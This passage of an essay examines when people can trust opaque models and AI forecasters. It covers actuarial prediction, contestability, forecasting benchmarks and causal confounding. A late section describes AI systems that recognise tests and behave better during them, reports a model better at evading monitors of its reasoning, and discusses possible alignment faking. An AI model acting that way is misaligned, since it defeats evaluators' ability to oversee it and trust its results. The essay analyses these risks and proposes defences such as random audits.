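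The earliest comparison Meehl found was from 1928. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men seeking parole in Illinois on 21 factors, such as whether they had ever held a job, with one point for each favourable answer. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the method with two prison psychiatrists:

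| | Right when predicting success on parole | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's formula | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The formula made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later reviews found the same pattern. William Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. Formulas were clearly better, by about five percentage points or more, in 46% of them, and experts in fewer than 6%. The other 48% were close. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that formulas did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and experts in 10%.

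This is strong evidence that experts rarely beat a good formula at such tasks, but much weaker evidence for accepting models whose reasoning is not understood. Anyone could work out Burgess's score on paper, and few of the methods in studies published before 2000 were as complex as today's neural networks.

Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepts the findings but calls the contest rigged, because scoring predictions by their average accuracy practically determines which method will win. Suppose a group of people have identical records, and a share *q* of them go on to violate parole. A rule that uses only the records has to give everyone in the group the same probability *p*. Its average squared error is

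*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best prediction is therefore the group's own violation rate, which is what a statistical formula tries to estimate. If 20 of 100 such men violate parole, a forecast of 20% for each gives an error of 0.16. An expert who gives half of them 10% and the other half 30%, with no real insight into which is which, has an error of 0.17.

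The calculation assumes that the expert knows nothing beyond the records. In Meehl's most famous example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. An expert who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table.

Suppose Glotz has a broken leg on 10 of 1,000 Fridays. The table predicts a cinema visit every week and is wrong 100 times. An expert who overrules it only for broken legs is wrong 90 times. If the expert also overrules it on 50 other Fridays because of hunches that are no better than chance, Glotz will go to the cinema on about 45 of them. The expert will then add about 45 errors and correct about 5, for a total of about 130. Meehl therefore proposed counting how often experts are right when they claim to have noticed an exception.

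Experts can still beat formulas when both are judged on average accuracy, because correctly spotting an exception that the formula misses improves an expert's average too. Recht is more persuasive about what the scores leave out. A judge may show mercy for reasons that no accuracy score measures, and a patient cares more about their own outcome than about the average. Formulas also become outdated if nobody maintains them, and professionals who always follow them can lose their skills.

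### Why a justified belief may not justify an action

Two doctors can believe the same reliable forecast and be justified in acting differently. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately for safety. Another, also for safety, waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Durán and Jongsma therefore conclude that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's action.

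As with the threshold for ovarian surgery, the choice depends on how someone weighs one harm against the other, and even a trial can't settle that. This gap between belief and action has little to do with opacity, because the two doctors would disagree just as much over a readable formula. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that an algorithm that offers only one treatment restricts patients' freedom to choose even if everyone understands it, while an opaque one that lists several options and their risks need not.

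Rare errors can also make it wrong to act on a belief that is very probably true. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single terrible mistake can be enough reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if its error rate hardly changes. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses Kathryn, a patient whom the program NarxCare wrongly flagged for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán replies to Humphreys that one should find out which indicator of reliability failed and distrust the algorithm only in the cases affected. NarxCare might still be reliable for patients who don't have pets' prescriptions in their names.

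That reply helps only after someone has found the cause. A simpler approach is to separate how often a model errs from how much harm an error does. If a face-recognition program is right about 999 of every 1,000 matches, the police have good reason to believe a match. But if courts jailed people on that evidence alone, they would jail one innocent person for every 999 guilty ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrongful conviction does and how easily the police could find other evidence.

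Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing an opaque model's predictions. They argue that it can't justify decisions with serious moral consequences, because people must be able to contest such decisions and someone must be answerable for them. A prisoner with a high risk score, for example, can't add circumstances that the model doesn't take as input. Smart and colleagues propose surrounding the model with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

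Defenders of opaque models can accept this, because such procedures can be built around an opaque model. A parole board could use an opaque score, hear the prisoner's objections and take responsibility for its decision. But the hearing would be pointless if board members always followed the score or had no other information about the prisoner. Good procedures also cost money. If an agency decides 10,000 cases a year and a tenth of the people appeal, three-hour hearings with only one official at each would take 3,000 hours of staff time, or nearly two full-time jobs.

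### Whether people are owed reasons

A defendant can't refuse jail the way a patient can refuse antibiotics, so many philosophers and lawyers think that public authorities owe people reasons for decisions about them. Reasons help people find mistakes and let the public judge whether officials are using their powers properly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that ordinary people can't be expected to test a model's reliability themselves, so the authority has to demonstrate it.

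The best reply is that an authority can give many reasons without explaining the model's inner workings. It can publish the test results, the list of inputs and the outcome the model predicts. It can also give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "you would have got this loan if your income had been £2,000 higher". A program can find such changes by running the model repeatedly with different inputs. Glenn Rodríguez, who found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, could have learned how much the error mattered if someone had corrected it and run the program again.

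But a counterfactual, such as telling a rejected applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, does not show that the model's rule is fair. Living in a different postcode might also have secured it, and a lender that mentioned only income would hide a factor many people would object to. A court has a stronger duty than a lender to defend the factors it uses, because a prisoner can't choose another court the way a rejected borrower can try another lender. An accurate forecast shows that a factor is useful for prediction, but not that it is an acceptable reason to jail someone.

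Wang and colleagues question the legitimacy of deciding how to treat people by predicting their individual futures, a practice they call *predictive optimisation*. They examined eight such systems, including tools for criminal justice and child welfare, and found that the same seven criticisms applied to each. For example, good predictions need not lead to good decisions, and giving people a real chance to contest decisions reduces the efficiency that was supposed to justify the system. Since developers promote these tools as accurate, fair and efficient, Wang and colleagues want developers to prove that the tools do no harm before anyone uses them.

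Defenders can answer that officials also make predictions, often badly. The New York bail research found evidence of systematic mistakes by judges. Recht notes that Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system and thought a formula could be fairer and less political. Rejecting a tool may leave a worse procedure in place, which is a good argument for comparing the tool with current practice rather than with an ideal.

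The comparison should also include policies that don't depend on predicting individuals. Alissa Fishbane and colleagues reported in 2020 that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21% among New Yorkers summoned for minor offences. The city could send everyone a reminder without predicting who would miss court.

### Reasons to distrust a reliable source

Even a reliable source can be wrong in a particular case, and sometimes the user has reason to suspect that it is. Philosophers call such a reason a *defeater*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice believes that a vase is red because it looks red. A friend then tells her that it is a white vase under red lamps. The information about the lamps is an *undercutting* defeater. It removes her reason for believing that the vase is red, but it isn't evidence that the vase is some other color, since a red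 vase would also look red under those lamps. The friend's statement that the vase is white is a *rebutting* defeater because it is direct evidence that her belief is false.

Lange considers when users should defer to an AI system that is more reliable than they are. The case for always deferring rests on the system's track record. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients and a doctor for 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of patients, and the model will be right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. A doctor who always follows the model will be right 90% of the time, compared with 85% for one who follows it in a random half of the disagreements.

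But doctors needn't choose at random when to disagree. Lange recommends following a model that has proved its superiority except in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the model.
2. There is evidence that the model is biased or keeps making the same error.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has relevant evidence that the model probably did not consider.

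A patient who looks well might be an example of the fourth. In the invented hospital test, 45% of all patients with a forecast of sepsis developed it, but only 15% of those in this group who looked well did, so a doctor there has good reason to lower the estimate for such a patient. If the rate had been 45% for them too, the patient's appearance would have added nothing to the forecast, perhaps because the network already used temperature and pulse. The doctor can't tell whether appearance adds anything by looking inside an opaque network, but the hospital can find out by counting how many patients with a sepsis forecast who look well go on to develop it.

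Opacity alone is not a reason to doubt a particular forecast, because the network's correct forecasts are as opaque as its wrong ones. It does make reasons for doubt harder to notice. A doctor using a readable formula could see that a forecast depended on a reading from a broken thermometer, but might miss this when using an opaque network. Lange also notes that AI systems often lack the signs of doubt, such as hesitation, that warn people when an expert is unsure. He thinks few current systems meet the conditions for this kind of deference, though specialised medical imaging tools come close.

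The third exception, which may be the most common in practice, arises when neither the model nor the expert is demonstrably more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that computational reliabilism can't guide users in such cases, and that a difference in reliability is rare and hard to establish. If a doctor and a model are each right about 80% of patients, each will be right in about half of the cases where they disagree on a yes-or-no question. Their track records then give no reason to prefer either answer, and the doctor needs new evidence about the patient.

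## Advice from AI systems on questions that cannot be scored

A hospital learns within days whether its sepsis network's prediction was right. People also ask AI systems what will happen over the next twenty years, or what a political party should do next month, and many of the answers can never be scored. The best of these systems have impressive track records, but on questions whose answers could be scored.

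### AI systems and superforecasters

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts on politics and economics predicted events barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people who did much better and called them superforecasters. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several language models.

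Half of ForecastBench's questions are about data series such as share prices. The other half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores about 50.

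*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for ordinary language models. Even the best forecasts leave a lot of uncertainty, since a forecaster could get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that did not.

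The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, they and the latest AI systems answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting for question difficulty. The institute warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed, but the margins of error are wide enough to hide a real difference. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

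The forecasting website Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same new questions, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In the latest comparison, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened, so a lead of 0.26 points means that the professionals' probabilities were typically about 0.3% higher. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was 20 points, or about 22% higher probabilities. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system in summer 2026.

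### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows its contestants the current market price for each market question, and a price of 36 cents on a one-dollar bet works as a forecast of 36%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that some AI systems mostly copy this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

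Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what pure copying would score. On market questions, ForecastBench's formula amounts to

score = 100 × (1 − √(C + A))

where A is the forecaster's average squared error minus the market's, and C is the market's average squared error over all the questions, which was about 0.077 in August 2026. Someone who submits the market's price on the day forecasts are due has an A of zero. The price that contestants see is ten days older and slightly less accurate.

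| Forecast | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Market price shown to contestants | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than copying the older price would have. Dominus also tested 527 entries separately and found that 442 did significantly worse than the due-date price. None did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests.

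Cassi's system beats the market if it is tested alone (p = 0.004). Dominus considers testing it alone fair because the Forecasting Research Institute had already singled it out. But the institute chose it because it ranked first on many of the same questions, and that ranking may partly reflect luck. The superforecasters, who also saw the market prices, beat the market by a similar margin, though on only 57 questions.

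Copying the market price does no harm to someone who only needs an accurate probability, but that person could look up the price. Copying matters more to a minister whose question nobody is betting on, because there is no price to copy. Without the price, ForecastBench's test models did little better than a forecaster who always answers 50%. The leading systems can search for information and would probably do much better, but their published scores don't show how much.

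### What the forecasting record supports

Suppose a small firm has to choose between a fixed and a variable interest rate before the US central bank's next meeting. The firm's choice has no effect on the bank, so it needs only a forecast of the bank's decision. The best AI systems have answered many similar questions about as well as the best human forecasters. The firm can reasonably act on their forecast without understanding how they made it.

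Policy advice often concerns the distant future, something that has never happened, or the effect of a choice. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but few of those questions have answers yet. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it would be foolish to doubt AI forecasters on questions such as who will win the next election. He is much less sure how they compare with thoughtful people at predicting how mass immigration will affect Western society over many decades.

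### Choosing a candidate

Alexander also describes how an accurate forecast about a choice can lead to bad advice. Suppose the US Democratic Party is choosing between Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as its presidential candidate. An adviser asks an AI forecaster for each one's chance of winning if nominated, and it gives 90% for Ocasio-Cortez and 50% for Newsom.

Both numbers could be correct even if Newsom is the stronger candidate. The AI might expect the party to nominate a socialist such as Ocasio-Cortez only during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans and elect almost any Democrat. Her nomination would then be evidence of a crisis. Here is a version with invented numbers:

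| | Party nominates | Chance of winning with Newsom | Chance of winning with Ocasio-Cortez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic crisis | Ocasio-Cortez | 95% | 90% |
| No crisis | Newsom | 50% | 40% |

Newsom has a better chance of winning than Ocasio-Cortez with or without a crisis. If the party followed the forecasts and switched to Ocasio-Cortez in a year without a crisis, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 40%. The economy is a confounder here, as the clouds were for the rain dance.

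Scoring the forecasts would make this worse. If one election in five takes place during a crisis, always nominating Newsom would win 59% of elections and always nominating Ocasio-Cortez would win 50%. The party needs these numbers to choose a nominee. But Ocasio-Cortez actually runs only during crises, when she wins 90% of the time. In those elections, a forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, and a forecast of 90% has an error of 0.09. The AI system that forecasts 90% therefore gets the better score, even though its answers lead the party to the wrong choice.

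The adviser could ask for separate forecasts with and without a crisis. Those forecasts would account for the economy, but a nomination can also be evidence of things the adviser did not think of, such as a scandal about a rival. Alexander suggests telling the AI to answer the causal question directly. FutureSearch, a company that let him try its AI forecaster, added a setting for this after reading his draft.

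An AI system may well understand the causal question and answer it sensibly, but an election can't show whether it did. If the party nominates Newsom and he loses, nobody learns how Ocasio-Cortez would have done. Even a thousand elections would reveal only the 90% and the 50% in the table, not the 95% or the 40%.

Researchers can score causal forecasts against experimental results, as Hewitt and colleagues did with GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments. A political party can show different advertisements to random groups of voters, so an AI system's record of predicting such tests is useful for choosing an advertisement. But the party can't run the same election twice with different candidates, so it can't use the same kind of test to check advice about which candidate to choose.

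### Setting a forecast aside

Alexander belongs to a movement that is putting much of its money and energy into a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. He asked two AI forecasters how likely such a treaty was. FutureSearch's gave 1% and one from the company Preseen gave 2.2%. He decided that this was not the kind of question they are good at, and did not give up on the treaty. He admits that this looks bad, because he had been criticising people for ignoring such forecasts and then rejected one "the first time they really challenge my worldview".

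Lange reasonably argued against deferring to a model outside the area where it has been validated. But the same rule should apply to forecasts that are easier to accept. Alexander had also asked whether a new project would help halve the number of colds by 2040. The AI forecasters gave 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, and Alexander found the agreement encouraging. That question is also about the distant future and something that has never happened. In such cases agreement is only weak support, because the forecasters may all have relied on the same evidence.

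His other reason for doubting the treaty forecast is that AI experts have sometimes predicted the future of AI better than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions from 2022 and found them about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so AI experts may still have done better on the AI questions.

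Even if the 1% forecast is right, the campaign could be worthwhile, depending on how much it raises the chance of a treaty. If the forecast already assumes that the campaign will go ahead, the campaign adds at most one percentage point, so it is worth its cost only if the treaty is worth at least 100 times that cost. Someone who expects the treaty to prevent a catastrophe might value it that highly, but should still ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

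People can guard against rejecting only unwelcome forecasts by deciding, before they see a system's answers, which questions they will trust it on. They can also examine the reasons it gives. For the question about colds, FutureSearch's system produced an explanation that included the 200 or more viruses that cause them, 50 years of failed vaccines, and citations to 212 sources. This explanation may not describe how the system arrived at 7%, but readers can check the facts and judge the argument.

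de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with Preseen, argues that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it. AI systems can answer such follow-up questions quickly and cheaply. A campaigner could also ask about earlier steps, such as whether the two governments will begin official talks on verification within a year. Such forecasts can be scored, though a system could be good at predicting talks and still be wrong about the treaty.

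### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers can be trusted without a track record. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted that Alpöge had worked with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

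People can be justified in believing the result without knowing how Claude found those 17 million lines or reading them all, which would take about 590 days at one line a second for eight hours a day. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Even an AI system whose proofs were wrong 99 times out of 100 would be useful, because the checker would reject the wrong ones. People still have to make sure that the checker works and that the statement it checked really is the Riemann hypothesis, but this is much easier than following the proof.

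Proofs in ordinary mathematical language need human judges. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a test in which about 30 experts reviewed AI systems' solutions to ten research problems.

Very little policy advice can be checked the way a Lean proof can. A program can confirm that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, however an AI system produced it, but it can't confirm that a pension reform will reduce poverty. A ministry can check parts of the advice on the reform, such as the arithmetic and the description of current law, though the forecast of the reform's effects remains uncertain.

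### Judging research proposals

Models can be excellent at problems with known answers and still be poor judges of which problems to work on. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of 50 research-level physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. A choice between research proposals can't be scored against an answer key in the same way.

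*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' opinions instead. A language model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them. At first, the researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and *TASTE* counted only judgements made with strong confidence. *TASTE* then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, for which estimated agreement was 77%.

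The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to.

Almost all the other models did about as well as guessing, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap between scored tests and practical work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top a general index of AI capabilities, but neither met the standard expected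 of an employee on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation.

If a model reached 77% on TASTE, it could predict a researcher's opinion about as well as another researcher could. That would be useful, but the score would not show that the preferred proposals lead to better research, because nobody carried them out. A model that disagreed with the researchers might be right. The test also leaves out most of the close choices, where advice would be especially valuable. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 1,099 real research proposals, but its labels also come from reviewers' opinions.

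A funder could learn more by funding a random sample of proposals, including some that experts rejected, and comparing the results several years later. If it funds only the experts' favourites, it never learns what the others would have produced, just as a court never learns whether the defendants it jailed before trial would have returned to court.

### When a system can recognise a test

The error bound for a held-out test assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the cases in use. If a system can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the test cases and the cases in use come from different populations, even if the questions are identical.

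Even without AI, a system can behave well when tested and differently in use. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the standard laboratory test and reduced harmful emissions during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have given the same clean results. The problem came to light after researchers measured emissions on the road.

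Suppose an AI system fails in a share *q* of cases when it sees no sign of a test, recognises a share *r* of test cases, and never fails in those. Its failure rate in tests is then

(1 − *r*) × *q*

If *q* is 2% and *r* is 90%, the failure rate in testing will be about 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in use. The system would get through 300 trials without a failure about 55% of the time. A system that failed in 2% of cases both in testing and in use would get through them only about 0.2% of the time. A larger test would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in testing, not the rate in use.

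A system can behave this way without intending to deceive. If training rewards caution mainly in situations that look like tests, the system may learn to be cautious only there.

OpenAI checks a model's written reasoning for what it calls verbalised metagaming, meaning discussion of how someone will grade or reward the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a model with no failures in testing may still be unreliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh such results together with the evidence on whether the model could tell it was being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the November system card for the next version, which reports more signs that the model was aware of being evaluated. That model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so a lack of such signs in the written reasoning is only weak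 evidence that a model is unaware of being evaluated.

These findings make good test results less convincing, but they don't show that the models behave worse in real use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was faking good behaviour. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model was faking.

Ordinary distribution shift is easier to deal with than a system that recognises tests. If a hospital's patients get older, the sepsis network still gives the same output for the same record, so staff can restore the error bound by testing it on a random sample of current patients. A system that recognises tests can give different answers for the same record in a test and on the ward, so a more up-to-date test set may not help. Ordinary shift can make a test score too low or too high, but a system that behaves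 better during tests always makes it too high. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but a more capable system may detect smaller differences between a test and real use.

Developers can train an AI forecaster on questions about next month and correct its mistakes, but they can't do this for questions about 2060. A system can often use the date in a long-term policy question to distinguish it from questions that will be scored soon. There is no evidence here that AI forecasters answer distant questions less carefully, but if they did, their scores on next month's events would not reveal it.

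### Evidence other than test scores

An organisation can avoid the problem by waiting until the system has answered before choosing which cases to check. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend decisions on 10,000 claims a month, and at the end of each month staff pick 300 at random to examine thoroughly. The system can't treat those 300 differently from the rest, because nobody has chosen them when it makes its recommendations. The error bound therefore applies to the claims the office actually handled that month.

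Such an audit finds only the mistakes that reviewers can recognise, and some of those will already have done harm. It can also miss rare failures, since 300 correct decisions are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. The office should therefore check the most serious decisions before they take effect.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Methods like those Fel and colleagues used on picture backgrounds might show whether a model's answer depends on signs that it is being tested. If researchers could suppress the model's response to those signs and its behaviour became worse, the earlier test results would have overstated how well it behaves outside tests. If its behaviour stayed the same, that would be some reassurance, but they might have missed other signs the model uses.

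Neither method can show whether a new pension policy will work in thirty years. A ministry can ask the AI system to list the claims its advice depends on, then have its own experts check them. Harford adds that forecasting can be valuable in itself because it makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together. They lose this benefit if they only ask a machine for a number. Where possible, the ministry can also try the policy in a few randomly chosen towns first. The trial could show whether people save and retire as the AI system predicted, though it would not measure poverty in thirty years.
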